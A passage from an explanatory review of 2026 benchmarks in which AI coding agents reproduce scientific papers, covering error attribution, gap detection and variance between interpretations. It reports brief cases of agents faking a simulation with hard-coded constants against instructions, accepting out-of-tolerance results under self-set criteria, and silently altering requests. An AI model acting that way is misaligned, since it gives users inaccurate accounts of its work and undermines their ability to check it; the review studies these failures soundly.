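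Mismatches between the paper and its code were the largest source of error, followed by the agents' own mistakes, which made up a smaller share for the strongest systems. Missing data and details lost in extraction accounted for much of the rest.

### A good guess can hide a gap

Kohler and colleagues give examples in which two agents faced the same omission and only one got it wrong. In one, the dataset recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not explain which number meant which party. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, assumed that 100 meant Democrat. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200, and its table received a B instead of a C on a scale from A to F.

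The better grade doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. Political scientists often use a numbering for American parties in which 100 means Democrat, so the wrong guess may have been the better informed one. The data might also have shown which party 100 stood for, for instance if they included the names of well-known politicians. An admissible reproduction has to fit the supporting material as well as the paper, so an agent that ignored such evidence would be at fault.

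In another example, a paper reported an F-statistic without specifying which version it was. Economists often estimate a cause's effect using an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through that cause, and they report an F-statistic to show that the instrument is strong enough. The authors' software had calculated the Kleibergen–Paap version, which allows for irregular errors in the data. Claude Code used the F-statistic that a Python library supplied, and its table got a D. OpenCode worked out the Kleibergen–Paap version by hand, and its table got a B.

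The papers omitted the same details for both agents, but the omissions led to larger errors for one than for the other. Counting the errors that a judge attributes to papers therefore underestimates the number of gaps. It can also make papers look clearer as agents improve, because better agents fill more gaps correctly.

A model could also fill a gap from memory if the paper or its code was in its training data. Kohler and colleagues checked for this with ten additional papers, five from before the models' knowledge cutoff and five from after it. They found no significant difference in performance, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect.

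### How reliable is the attribution?

The researchers themselves checked 53 of the discrepancies, from six tables in four short papers. They confirmed 49 as meaningful differences between the two programs. Of the 49 labels assigning a cause, they judged 33 correct and six wrong, and were unsure about ten. They confirmed a smaller share of the labels that attributed the difference to the paper (19 of 29) than of those that attributed it to the agent (11 of 13).

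People found the causes hard to judge too. When two of the researchers independently checked the same 27 labels, they agreed on only 13, mostly because one chose "unsure" more often. There is no reliable answer key to measure the language model against.

The choice of judge also affects the result. Kohler and colleagues gave 334 discrepancies to a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which attributed 45 per cent of them to the agents, whereas GPT-5.4 had attributed 33 per cent. Both judges therefore attributed most of the discrepancies to something other than the agent. There was no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favoured agents built on GPT models. Both judges assigned the lowest shares of agent error to the same two systems, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code, so the comparison between agents is more reliable than the percentages.

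The judge's labels for one political-science table seem inconsistent. The original analysis used a specialised method to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Several agents replaced this method with a simpler one. The judge attributed Claude Code's substitution to a failure to follow the description, but attributed similar substitutions by other agents to omissions in the paper. The substitutions differed, so both labels could be right, but all the agents worked from the same description.

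A more basic weakness is that the judge and the human checkers compared programs by reading them. A difference between two programs can look important but hardly change the numerical result. To establish the cause, someone has to change only the suspected step and run the program again, as the Princeton group did with the Berkeley water simulation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a similar test when researchers blame a failure on something earlier in an agent's run.

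Results also vary between repeated runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same systems again, more than 80 per cent of tables stayed within one grade, but many individual coefficients changed substantially. A wrong coefficient from a single run is therefore weak evidence against either the paper or the agent.

### When experts have already reproduced the paper

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) tried to rule out inadequate papers before testing any agents. Research groups at Peking University nominated physics papers that described their calculations in detail and were self-contained. For each paper, one specialist reproduced the results and another checked the work. The benchmark has 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics. Agents received the full paper and had to write the program from scratch.

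The overall score was a weighted sum:

S = 0.05 S_method + 0.30 S_code + 0.60 S_data + 0.05 S_complete.

The best system, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 34 per cent overall. On the four parts, it scored 78 per cent for understanding the method, 43 per cent for writing correct code, 21 per cent for obtaining the right numbers and 92 per cent for producing all the required files. A quarter of its overall score came from understanding the method and producing the files. A complete success required more than 90 per cent on every part, and no system achieved this on any task.

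Many of the failures had nothing to do with missing information:

- In a task on ultrashort laser pulses, an agent left out a standard reordering step before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the part of the output that mattered was almost empty.
- In a nuclear-physics task, an agent solved a simpler equation than the one in the paper. The total binding energies were reasonable, but individual energy levels were wrong by 6 to 14 megaelectronvolts, and the tolerance was 0.5.
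- In a task on condensed matter, an agent wrote what looked like a full simulation, then drew the graphs from a formula with constants it had typed in. The instructions had forbidden this.

Agents also imposed conventions that the papers did not use. In one task, an older paper simulated quarks on a grid and described them by their mass, but the agent switched to a more modern parameter, κ. It then misread the paper's symbol k as κ. In the paper, k stood for the string tension, which measures the pull between distant quarks.

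If an expert reproduces a result that an agent couldn't, the agent is more likely to be at fault, but the paper may still be incomplete. The expert's success shows that at least one implementation consistent with the paper's description gives the published result, but others may not. The expert may also have supplied a missing detail out of habit, without noticing that the paper omits it. Qiu and colleagues report that agents went wrong when filling in partly specified details, such as starting values and the rule for when to stop a calculation. They describe these types of failure but don't count them, so their analysis can't show what proportion came from gaps in the papers.

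The original authors can provide a firmer reference than an outside expert. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on 85 claims from ten papers. The language model that graded the agents could see reproduction steps based on information from the original authors, but the agents could not. The best system succeeded on 53 per cent of the claims, and agents did worst when they had to rebuild the whole procedure from the paper's text.

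The most common problems included incomplete procedures and departures from the method. These labels don't establish that the agent was at fault, because a step missing from its procedure may also have been missing from the paper. Comparing the agent's procedure with the original can reveal differences, but judging whether the agent should have known better requires checking the paper. Huang and colleagues compared the grader's scores with those of experts on 40 runs and found substantial agreement. They were more cautious about the grader's labels for causes of failure, which they treat as a guide to overall patterns and not as reliable explanations of individual runs.

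Without a human reproduction, the cause of some failures can't be determined. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce the central result of each of 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent carried out the described experiment faithfully but missed the published number by more than the tolerance. The researchers had not reproduced the papers on their own computers, so they could not tell whether a miss came from the agent's errors, random variation or differences in hardware.

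Other failures in their study were easier to classify, such as the 63 attempts in which the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. But the published material could also contribute to what looked like an agent's mistake. Agents sometimes tested the wrong released model or file, and for seven papers the released settings contradicted the paper.

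### Missing data, faulty grading and unhelpful instructions

A failed reproduction can have causes other than the paper or the agent. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) reports a newer test, in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers that used SEER, a large US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4 per cent of the claims, came close on 3.5 per cent, and failed on the other 420.

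| Cause of failure | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable or revised data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's errors | 48 | 11.4% |
| Analysis not fully specified | 47 | 11.2% |
| Unavailable software | 28 | 6.7% |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected errors in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |

The registry had changed since many of the papers appeared. Its April 2022 release left out Detroit, for example, so researchers can no longer recover the exact groups of patients behind some older studies, even with a perfect description of the analysis.

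Incomplete descriptions accounted for only about 2 per cent of all the claims, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that they were the largest source of error. This may be because the agent in the cancer study could read the whole paper, including its results. If the text had two meanings, the agent could try both and keep the one that matched the results, which the agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues could not do. The two studies also counted different things. The cancer study classified failed claims, while Kohler and colleagues classified differences between programs.

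Grading can make a correct result look like a failure. Kohler and colleagues inspected the coefficients furthest from the published values and found that most of these errors came from mismatched units. An agent might correctly calculate an effect in cents when the paper reported it in dollars, and the comparison program would treat the answer as a hundred times too large.

Sometimes the agent needs better instructions about its tools. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for density-functional theory. In early runs, the agent often wrongly decided that the program could not perform a calculation and skipped it. Huang then gave the agent two short guides to the software and told it to consult them before giving up. In a test on 15 papers, with the papers and model unchanged, the agent no longer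 made this mistake.

### When the published number may be wrong

In the full study, from April 2026, Huang reports that 75.8 per cent of 571 numerical claims came within 5 per cent of the published value. The typical deviation was 0.9 per cent.

One of the larger disagreements concerned the semiconductor tungsten disulphide. The paper gave the gap between two of its energy levels as 0.571 electronvolts, while the agent calculated 0.429. Experiments put it at 0.400 to 0.410. The agent's general method seemed sound, because it had reproduced the paper's value for a closely related material, molybdenum disulphide, to within 2 per cent. The agent attributed its disagreement with the paper to the paper's approximation for the inner electrons. The published value is probably too high, but the agent's answer would fail a benchmark that scores only agreement with the paper.

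The agent raised concerns about the science in 47 of the 111 papers, although it was asked only to reproduce results. Huang sorted the 88 concerns into categories. Only five were about omissions, and far more were about possible errors or biases in the published work. The concerns are unconfirmed, and the agent can be wrong. In a longer critique of one paper, it fitted a straight line to three vibration frequencies and reported a negative value, which a reviewer found to be an artefact of the fit.

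### Why success rates range from 0 to 100 per cent

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, July 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, reproduced four papers three times each without using the authors' code. The agent listed 158 results to reproduce and matched all of them. But it chose which results to list and decided what counted as a match, using the original paper's standard if it stated one. For one paper, it listed eight results in two runs and 25 in the third.

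Hans and Bilionis then applied their own fixed limits to 13 numerical results from each of the three runs. Of the 39 values, 37 were within the limits. The agent had accepted the other two as matches, although one had an error of 4.8 per cent where the limit was 1 per cent.

The table compares this result with the others. All the studies date from 2026.

| Study | Best system or model tested | What it had to do | Success rate |
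|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, March | GPT-5.3-Codex | Score above 90% on all four parts of a physics task | 0% |
| Kohler and colleagues, April | GPT-5.4 | Get a coefficient within 1.96 standard errors | over 80% |
| Huang, April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Get within 5% on claims it chose to attempt | 75.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, May | Best of five systems | Score at least 4 out of 5 on a claim chosen by experts | 53% |
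| Hans and Bilionis, July | GPT-5.4 | Meet acceptance rules that it set itself | 100% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, September | Muse Spark 1.2 | Reproduce a paper's central result without released code | 15% |
| Liu and colleagues, October | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reproduce a claim, within 5% if numerical | 77.4% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study counts, since it is easier to get most of a paper's numbers right than all of them. In the study of 111 physics papers, three-quarters of the claims came within 5 per cent, but only six papers (about 5 per cent) received the top grade, which required every attempted claim to meet the tolerance the agent had set. That share is much closer to the zero in PRBench than the study's headline figures are.

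The success rate also depends on how freely the agent can choose its claims. Huang excluded any claim that the agent said was beyond its software, its knowledge or its time limit of a few hours. In a study of a similar field, Huang and colleagues had experts choose the claims, and the success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower. But they graded the method as well as the result, so the choice of claims may not explain the whole difference.

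Tolerances are hard to compare across fields. Suppose a published coefficient is 3, with a standard error of 1. Any answer from 1.04 to 4.96 is within 1.96 standard errors, but only answers from 2.85 to 3.15 are within 5 per cent. If the standard error were 0.05, the standard-error rule would be stricter than the percentage rule. The standard-error rule is used to test whether the difference is large compared with the statistical uncertainty, while the percentage rule is used to test whether the agent recovered the published number.

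Established software makes some tasks much easier. An agent using Quantum ESPRESSO relies on a program that specialists have tested for years, so the agent mainly has to choose the right settings. In PRBench, the agent had to write the simulation itself, so one misplaced factor could ruin the result. It also had limited memory and time, and some correct methods failed because the agent's implementation exceeded those limits.

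How a study selects papers affects both the success rate and whether a failure can be blamed on the paper or the agent. Kohler and colleagues required a successful rerun of each paper's code, which shows that the code is sound but reveals little about the text. PRBench selected papers for their text. The four papers in the study by Hans and Bilionis included well-known methods that a model could have learned about in training, and Bilionis was an author of one of the papers. The agent could also see the published results and revise its work until it matched them. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that passing their checks does not show that the agent's implementation is the only one consistent with the paper.

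They also found that details missing from a paper could change a number greatly without causing a failure. In one task, the agent had to recover a coefficient in a fluid flow equation. Its errors in the three runs were 7.3, 0.14 and 0.014 per cent, all within the 10 per cent limit. The original papers often did not report the random seeds and sampled data that would fix a single answer, so a stricter limit would have turned some of this variation into failures.

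In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best success rate was 41 per cent for papers released with code, data and trained models, and 15 per cent for papers released without code. These were different papers, however, and those without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. The agents also stopped early in failed attempts, using on average 29 per cent of their computing allowance. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its success rates do not measure the best systems available even in September.

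All the systems in the table are older than the leading models of December 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer of the plain coding mistakes seen in PRBench. But even more capable models can't recover patient records that a registry has withdrawn, and they can only guess at a choice that neither the paper nor the data reveals.

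## Can AI systems notice that a detail is missing?

An agent that guesses a missing detail does less harm if it knows it is guessing and says so. This takes four separate abilities. With the invented sleep paper, the agent has to notice that the rule for excluding reaction times is incomplete. It has to identify what is missing, which is whether the rule applies to all participants together or to each group separately. It then has to ask the authors or look for the answer in their code or data. If that fails, it has to choose a sensible default and report it, for instance by stating that it applied the rule within each group and that the other reading gives a smaller difference.

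### Noticing and locating a gap

Ma and colleagues built their benchmark, IdeaAmbig, to test the first three abilities. They added 497 artificial gaps to the 163 real ones, for a total of 660 cases. They made each artificial gap by removing, blurring or contradicting one detail in a complete description. Every case has a version with the gap filled. The descriptions are reconstructions of methods, and the models in the main tests saw neither the original papers nor their code.

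Thirteen language models had to decide whether a description was ready to implement, locate the gap in an incomplete one, and, once shown the gap, write a question or search instruction to find the missing detail. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on all three tasks. For comparison, two machine-learning researchers did the same tasks on 100 of the cases, and a third settled their disagreements. Scores in the table are out of 100.

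| Task | GPT-5.6-Sol, real gaps | GPT-5.6-Sol, artificial gaps | People, real gaps | People, artificial gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description is ready | 67.5 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| Locate the gap (strict measure) | 9.6 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Ask about the gap once shown it | 80.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 97.0 |

The first row is close to the percentage of correct decisions, so guessing would score about 50. On the real cases, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted 31 of 100 incomplete descriptions and rejected 34 of 100 complete ones. Its correct decisions usually came with a poor explanation. Both the decision and the reasoning were fully right in only 3 of the 200 cases.

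In one of its mistakes, the model accepted a description that left out a step of the graph attention network, because the scores, the weights and the way of combining them were all included. Suspecting a gap requires knowledge of what such networks usually contain.

### Why the strict measure understates detection

To succeed, the model had to describe the right gap, label it correctly as an omission, an ambiguity or an inconsistency, and put it in the right one of ten narrower categories. Ma and colleagues averaged the success rates of these categories to get the 9.6, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. The model met all three requirements in 7 of the 163 real cases (4 per cent) and described the right gap in 26 (16 per cent).

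Even 16 per cent understates how often the model can notice a gap. When Ma and colleagues asked the same model only to describe the gap, without labelling it, it found 66 of the 163, or 40.5 per cent. The scoring was no more lenient, because neither figure depends on the labels being right. Having to classify the gap must have changed which gap the model described, perhaps because it looked for a problem that fitted a category. The 40.5 per cent is the better guide to whether an agent could tell a user what is missing, but the model still missed most of the gaps.

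The model could also name only one gap, and its answer counted only if that gap was the one in the answer key. One description of an image-analysis network mentions an "8 × 8 cell grid" but omits the final layer, which produces 65 numbers for each cell. GPT-5.6-Sol asked whether the phrase meant cells of 8 by 8 pixels or a grid with 8 rows and 8 columns. The question is reasonable, since a 640 by 480 pixel picture would have 4,800 cells on the first reading and 64 on the second, but it counted as a miss. Near misses like this made up 18 per cent of the model's answers. Another 66 per cent named a different problem. Flaws in the answer key probably don't explain most of those, because reviewers had searched every description for other gaps, found an equally serious one in about 5 per cent of the real cases, and repaired or removed the cases that failed the check.

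Giving the model more attempts hardly helped. In five attempts, it found the right gap at least once in 23.3 per cent of the real cases. When it had to choose the best of its five answers, it was right in only 8 per cent, half its success rate with a single attempt.

People did much better, scoring 52 under the strict measure, so a careful reader can see many of the gaps from the text alone. But that score came from a sample of 50 real cases and combined the work of up to three researchers, who still fell well short of finding every gap.

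### Asking a useful question

The model's score for asking questions was 80.6 when it was shown the gap and 13.6 when it had to find the gap itself. It can therefore word a question well enough, and its main difficulty is finding the gap.

In most of the remaining failures, the AI system asked for too little information. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol asked which of two inputs to TimeMixer, a forecasting model, should receive the past values of outside variables. One of those inputs also requires a change to another setting, so a user could answer the question correctly and still end up with the wrong program.

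Nobody answered these questions. Instead, another language model judged whether an answer would have filled the gap. In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues made an agent look for the answer. They chose 20 artificial gaps, told the agent what was missing, and gave it the paper, which contained the missing detail. The agent could search the text and open passages up to ten times. It recovered the detail in nine cases and cited adequate evidence in eight, but did both in only five. Twenty hand-picked cases can't establish a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can fail to find a detail even when it has been told what is missing and given the right document.

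### What happens when someone supplies the answer

Ma and colleagues also tested how much supplying the missing information helped. GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 50 incomplete descriptions of real methods as full specifications, once unaided and once after being shown the gap, a question about it and the correct answer. Two people who didn't know which version they were reading judged 14 per cent of the unaided specifications ready to implement, compared with 98 per cent of those written with the answer.

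The improvement is this large in much part because of the test's design. The judges considered only the part of the method that the gap affected, and the model had just received the detail that this part lacked. The share of specifications that contained the missing detail was also 14 per cent without help and 98 per cent with it. The experiment therefore measures how often the model supplies the right detail unaided and how reliably it uses a detail it is given. It doesn't measure whether an agent would have found the gap, whether anyone would have answered its question, or whether the finished program would reproduce the paper's results.

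In a follow-up with 20 artificial gaps, Ma and colleagues also ran code. Each gap concerned a small component, such as a loss function or a data-cleaning rule, and they chose the tests before looking at any program. Without the missing detail, 70 per cent of the programs ran, but only 30 per cent did what the authors' version did. With the detail supplied, 95 per cent ran and 90 per cent matched the authors' version. At least eight of the 20 programs written without the detail therefore ran without errors but behaved differently from the authors' version.

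In the first experiment, the judges found an unsupported assumption in only 3 of the 50 unaided specifications, which suggests that most left the gap open. Code can't leave it open, so whoever writes the program from a vague specification has to choose the missing detail. If an agent writes the program, it may use a default without anyone noticing.

### Comparing the paper with its code

A missing detail should be easier to notice when a model can compare the paper with its code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave 22 language models papers together with their code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The benchmark contains 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers, and 543 that a language model created, mostly by altering code. In each, the code does something different from what the paper describes, or one omits a step that the other includes. The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs,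 trivial engineering details, and default settings that a user can change to match the paper.

One paper describes adjusting the numbers inside a neural network by multiplying them by σ and adding μ. Its code first maps both σ and μ into the range from 0 to 1. The adjustment described in the paper can enlarge or shrink a number and shift it up or down, but the one in the code can only shrink the number and then shift it up.

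The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7 per cent), and most of the discrepancies they reported were genuine. Models had particular trouble with details that the paper omitted. When a paper describes a step differently from the code, a model can check the paper's sentence against the code. An omitted step has no such sentence, so the model has to go through the code, which is typically more than twice as long as the paper, and check whether the paper mentions each step.

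To verify the real discrepancies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 had already each read a description of the suspected problem and looked for it in the paper and code. A person decided the cases where they disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore confirm many discrepancies that it failed to find unprompted, much as GPT-5.6-Sol could ask good questions about gaps it had overlooked.

### Familiar designs in place of the paper's own

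Agents probably behave similarly when a detail is missing and when they ignore one that is stated. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the second situation. It broke 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 separate requirements, all stated in the text, and had agents write code for each paper. It tested all 12 combinations of four models and three scaffolds. A language model scored the code on each requirement from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 1 (faithful), with 0.25 for code that replaced the central mechanism with another. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in PaperCoder, a scaffold designed to turn papers into code.

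| Type of requirement | Average of all 12 combinations | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical values | 0.290 | 0.470 |
| Methods and formulas | 0.244 | 0.299 |
| Order of steps | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Datasets, comparisons and measures | 0.160 | 0.209 |
| Overall | 0.221 | 0.301 |

One of the papers describes SAM 2, a system that picks out objects in images and video. The paper specifies an image-processing network called Hiera, which works in four stages at different resolutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a general programming scaffold, instead built a standard vision transformer, which keeps the same resolution throughout. It also left out the pre-training the paper called for. For the part of SAM 2 that compares each frame with stored earlier ones, it joined the frames together and used an ordinary attention layer.

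Hu and colleagues conclude that agents fall back on "familiar implementation templates". An agent in PRBench did the same when it replaced an older paper's quark mass with a more modern parameter. But templates don't explain all the low scores. Some of the code was unfinished, and each agent had only 45 minutes per paper. Among the requirements that scored zero, about 41 per cent had code with the right names but the wrong content, and 16 per cent had only a placeholder. These shares are approximate because Hu and colleagues got them by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. Scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 0.120 across the three scaffolds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.283, so newer models may well keep closer to the text.

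The papers state every requirement in SA-Bench, so its scores don't directly measure how agents handle underspecification. But they give a reason to distrust an agent's defaults. If an agent uses a standard vision transformer where the paper names another network, it will probably also use one where the paper names none. A reader can catch the first substitution by comparing the code with the paper, but can't catch the second that way because the paper names no network to compare.

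### Asking or assuming

A default that happens to be right can still be a problem if nobody knows the agent chose it. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores such undisclosed choices separately. It contains 1,142 requests for calculations in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, each with up to ten missing or conflicting details. The assistant can ask one question at a time before writing a final specification. Another language model plays the user and answers from a complete version of the request.

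A request to simulate the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, for example, might omit the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. The flow behind the cylinder is steady at low Reynolds numbers and forms a trail of vortices at higher ones. An assistant that picks a number without asking may accurately simulate a different flow from the one the user wanted.

GPT-5.2 was the best model at asking for missing details, raising and correctly resolving every gap in 52.7 per cent of cases. (The abstract gives this figure for fluid mechanics alone, but the discussion gives it as the overall score and 29.8 per cent as the best in fluid mechanics.) Contradictions were easier because both conflicting statements are there to compare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with 82.7 per cent of those cases. Missing numerical settings and solver choices were among the hardest. Depending on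 the model, only about 10 to 21 per cent of them were correct in the final specification, whether or not the assistant had asked about them.

All five models sometimes reached the right specification without pointing out the problem, on average in 8.2 per cent of the cases with missing details and 14.7 per cent of those with contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 silently corrected 31.5 per cent of the contradictory requests about differential equations and openly resolved none. The user then gets a correct specification but never learns that the request contradicted itself. Somasekharan and colleagues call this a reproducibility risk, because nobody can check an assumption that the assistant didn't mention.

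Asking isn't always worth the trouble, though. Let p be the chance that the default is wrong, L the cost of a wrong result, q the chance of getting a useful answer and k the cost of asking. Asking pays when

q × p × L > k.

Suppose the default has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, half of all authors reply, and asking takes two hours. If a mistake would waste 100 hours, asking saves ten hours on average, which is clearly worth the two hours. If a mistake would waste only five hours, asking saves half an hour on average, so the agent should choose a default and declare it.

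The simulated user made q unrealistically high because it always replied and had access to the complete request. In the cancer biology project, the original authors gave no help with about a third of the experiments. A user who wants a new simulation also knows what they want, whereas a scientist asked about a ten-year-old paper may have forgotten what they did.

When a calculation takes little time and compute, an agent can try both readings before asking the authors. If the result barely changes, the agent can note its choice and carry on. If the result changes a lot, the agent has a precise question for the authors and can report the difference even if they never reply. When each attempt requires weeks of training or a new batch of mice, trying both readings is much harder, and it makes sense to ask before starting.

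None of the four benchmarks gives specific credit when an agent chooses a sensible default and openly declares it. Yet declaring it takes only a sentence, and is the most an agent can do when it can't reach the authors.

### The cost of false alarms

An agent that questions everything would miss few gaps, but it would be no help with a paper that is already clear. SciConvBench partly measures this problem by recording what proportion of an assistant's questions concern a real gap. But every request in it has something wrong, so it doesn't test whether the assistant can leave a complete request alone.

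IdeaAmbig also includes complete descriptions, and GPT-5.6-Sol flagged 34 per cent of the real ones as incomplete. It flagged 69 per cent of the incomplete descriptions. The share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common incomplete descriptions are. If half of all descriptions were incomplete, about two-thirds of its warnings would be correct. If only one in ten were incomplete, 100 descriptions would produce about seven correct warnings and 31 false ones.

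Most of the other models did worse. On the real cases, ten of the 13 flagged complete descriptions more often than incomplete ones. Qwen3-8B, for instance, rejected 79 per cent of the complete descriptions and 65 per cent of the incomplete ones, so its warnings would have been more accurate if reversed. This pattern is unlikely to be chance across ten models. Filling a gap adds technical detail, which may give a model more to flag. People did not show this pattern, so the complete descriptions can't have been as doubtful as the models' flags implied.

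False alarms waste the time of authors, who may stop replying, and of users, who may start to ignore the warnings that matter. They can also do damage if an agent mistakes a clear instruction for an ambiguous one and replaces it with its own choice. Several entries in the astronomy audit were false alarms, such as the two periods listed for one planet, and someone had to check the original paper to dismiss them. An agent could screen out many false alarms by stating the two readings it has in mind and showing that they lead to different results.

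## How can a benchmark measure the difficulty caused by missing information?

A low score can't show whether a task was hard or its description was unclear. Suppose an agent matches 30 of 100 published results. It may have lacked the skill to write the other 70 programs, or it may have written them correctly but interpreted the papers differently from their authors. Sorting the failures by cause is unreliable, because both people and language models often disagree about the labels. Researchers can learn more by changing the information the agent receives and keeping everything else the same. Several recent studies have each tested part of this design.

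### Listing the open choices

The measurement starts with a list of the choices that a paper leaves open and the options for each. If the code is available, comparing it with the text will reveal many of these choices. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against the requirements for reproducing them. Of the gaps they found, 26.2 per cent were missing hyperparameters, 21.9 per cent were vague descriptions, and 13.4 per cent were details for which the paper only referred readers elsewhere. A checklist of such categories is a useful start, but it will miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites Bertran and colleagues, who compared 1,120 items from their AI analysts' work with a fixed list and found that about a third were not on it.

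Gao and Xiao automated this step for ten papers from a management journal. One agent read each paper with its data and code and listed the options. A second agent, which had not helped write the list, rated every option before any agent calculated a result. Of the 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Another agent then wrote programs to run the most important combinations, 1,755 in all.

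Gao and Xiao were testing whether each paper's conclusion was robust, so their lists included alternatives to choices that the papers stated clearly. In three papers, the second agent rated the authors' own main choice invalid. A reproduction benchmark should instead keep to the paper's stated choices, even poor ones. Where the text leaves a choice open, experts should judge which options are admissible before they see any results. Otherwise they may favour the options that lead to the published number.

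Experts will not always agree on what is reasonable. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics whether 40 analyses by AI agents contained a major error. Three reviewers judged each analysis. Their average agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A benchmark can therefore calculate specification noise twice, once for the options that every expert accepts and once for those that most experts accept. The disagreement hardly matters if the two values are close. Otherwise, the benchmark should report both, because a single figure would hide a dispute about the field's standards.

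### Separating the sources of variation

The next step is to run the admissible combinations and measure how much the results differ. The range used so far for specification noise is easy to understand, but variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is more useful here because variances from different sources can be added together.

Let Y be the result of one attempt, and let c be the reading of the paper behind it. For attempts inside the admissible set,

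Var(Y) = Var_c(E[Y | c]) + E_c(Var(Y | c)).

The first term, the *variance between interpretations*, measures how much the average result changes from one interpretation to another. This is specification noise expressed as a variance. The second term, the *variance between repeated runs* of one interpretation, comes from random numbers. This formula is the law of total variance. Miao and colleagues use it to separate the effect of choosing a different analysis from the effect of collecting a different sample.

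Real attempts also include mistakes. Write σ²_S for the variance between interpretations and σ²_R for the variance between runs. Suppose a fraction e of attempts falls outside the admissible set. These mistaken attempts have mean μ_E and variance σ²_E, and the admissible ones have mean μ_A. Then

Var(Y) = (1 − e)(σ²_S + σ²_R) + eσ²_E + e(1 − e)(μ_A − μ_E)².

The last two terms are the contribution of mistakes, which can be much larger than the rest. In the invented sleep paper, suppose half of all careful readers find that a sleepless night slows reactions by 170 milliseconds and half find 200. The variance between interpretations is then 15² = 225. Suppose also that random resampling in the analysis adds a variance of 5² = 25, and that one attempt in ten subtracts the two groups in the wrong order, so that correct attempts average 185 and mistaken ones −185. The total variance is then 12,571,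 and mistakes account for 98 per cent of it. The standard deviation is 112 milliseconds across all attempts but about 16 across the admissible ones, so someone who saw only the overall figure might think the paper was much more ambiguous than it is.

Repeated runs of one agent mix these terms together. To separate them, the benchmark's designers have to write and check one program for each reading, then run each program several times with different random seeds. With R runs per reading, run noise adds roughly σ²_R/R to the variance of the readings' averages, so the designers should subtract that amount.

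The formula holds for any probabilities of the different readings, but its result depends on them, so whoever uses it has to state how likely each reading is. Miao and colleagues stress the same point about their own measure. The readings must also be attempts to measure the same thing, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a formal requirement for different wordings of a prompt. Anyone calculating a variance must first convert the results to the same unit.

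The second reading of one paper has nothing in common with the second reading of another. *Brittlebench* (2026) handles a similar problem, variations in the wording of test questions, by treating the variations as belonging to each question separately. A benchmark of papers can likewise calculate the variance within each paper. Before averaging over papers, it should divide each variance by the square of that paper's tolerance, because papers report results in different units, such as kiloparsecs and milliseconds.

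### Choices that interact

Changing one choice at a time saves effort but can mislead, because the effect of one choice can depend on another. Suppose a paper doesn't say which of two samples to use or whether to apply a mask. The first sample gives 10 without the mask and 12 with it, while the second gives 12 without the mask and 10 with it. On average, neither the sample nor the mask has any effect, yet the results still differ by 2. Starting from the first sample without the mask, changing either choice alone raises the result by 2. Someone who added these two effects would expect 14 from changing both, but the result is 10.

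Running every combination avoids this error, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049. Gao and Xiao combined only the four to eight choices that the second agent judged most important and fixed the others at a reasonable default, which left roughly 100 to 250 combinations for most papers. This works if the agent's judgement is right. A check that takes little compute is to run a few dozen combinations drawn at random from the full list and see whether any result falls outside the range already found.

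### The guessing ceiling

Most benchmarks accept only the published result, within some tolerance. Imagine an implementer who never makes a mistake but can't tell which reading the authors used. If the paper allows N equally likely readings and only one gives an accepted result, a single try succeeds with probability 1/N. At least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

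| | 12 readings | 6 readings |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| At least one of five independent tries | 35% | 60% |
| At least one of five tries, with a different reading each time | 42% | 83% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real paper. The twelve paths in the Milky Way study, for example, were not equally likely, and the text seems to rule out half of them.

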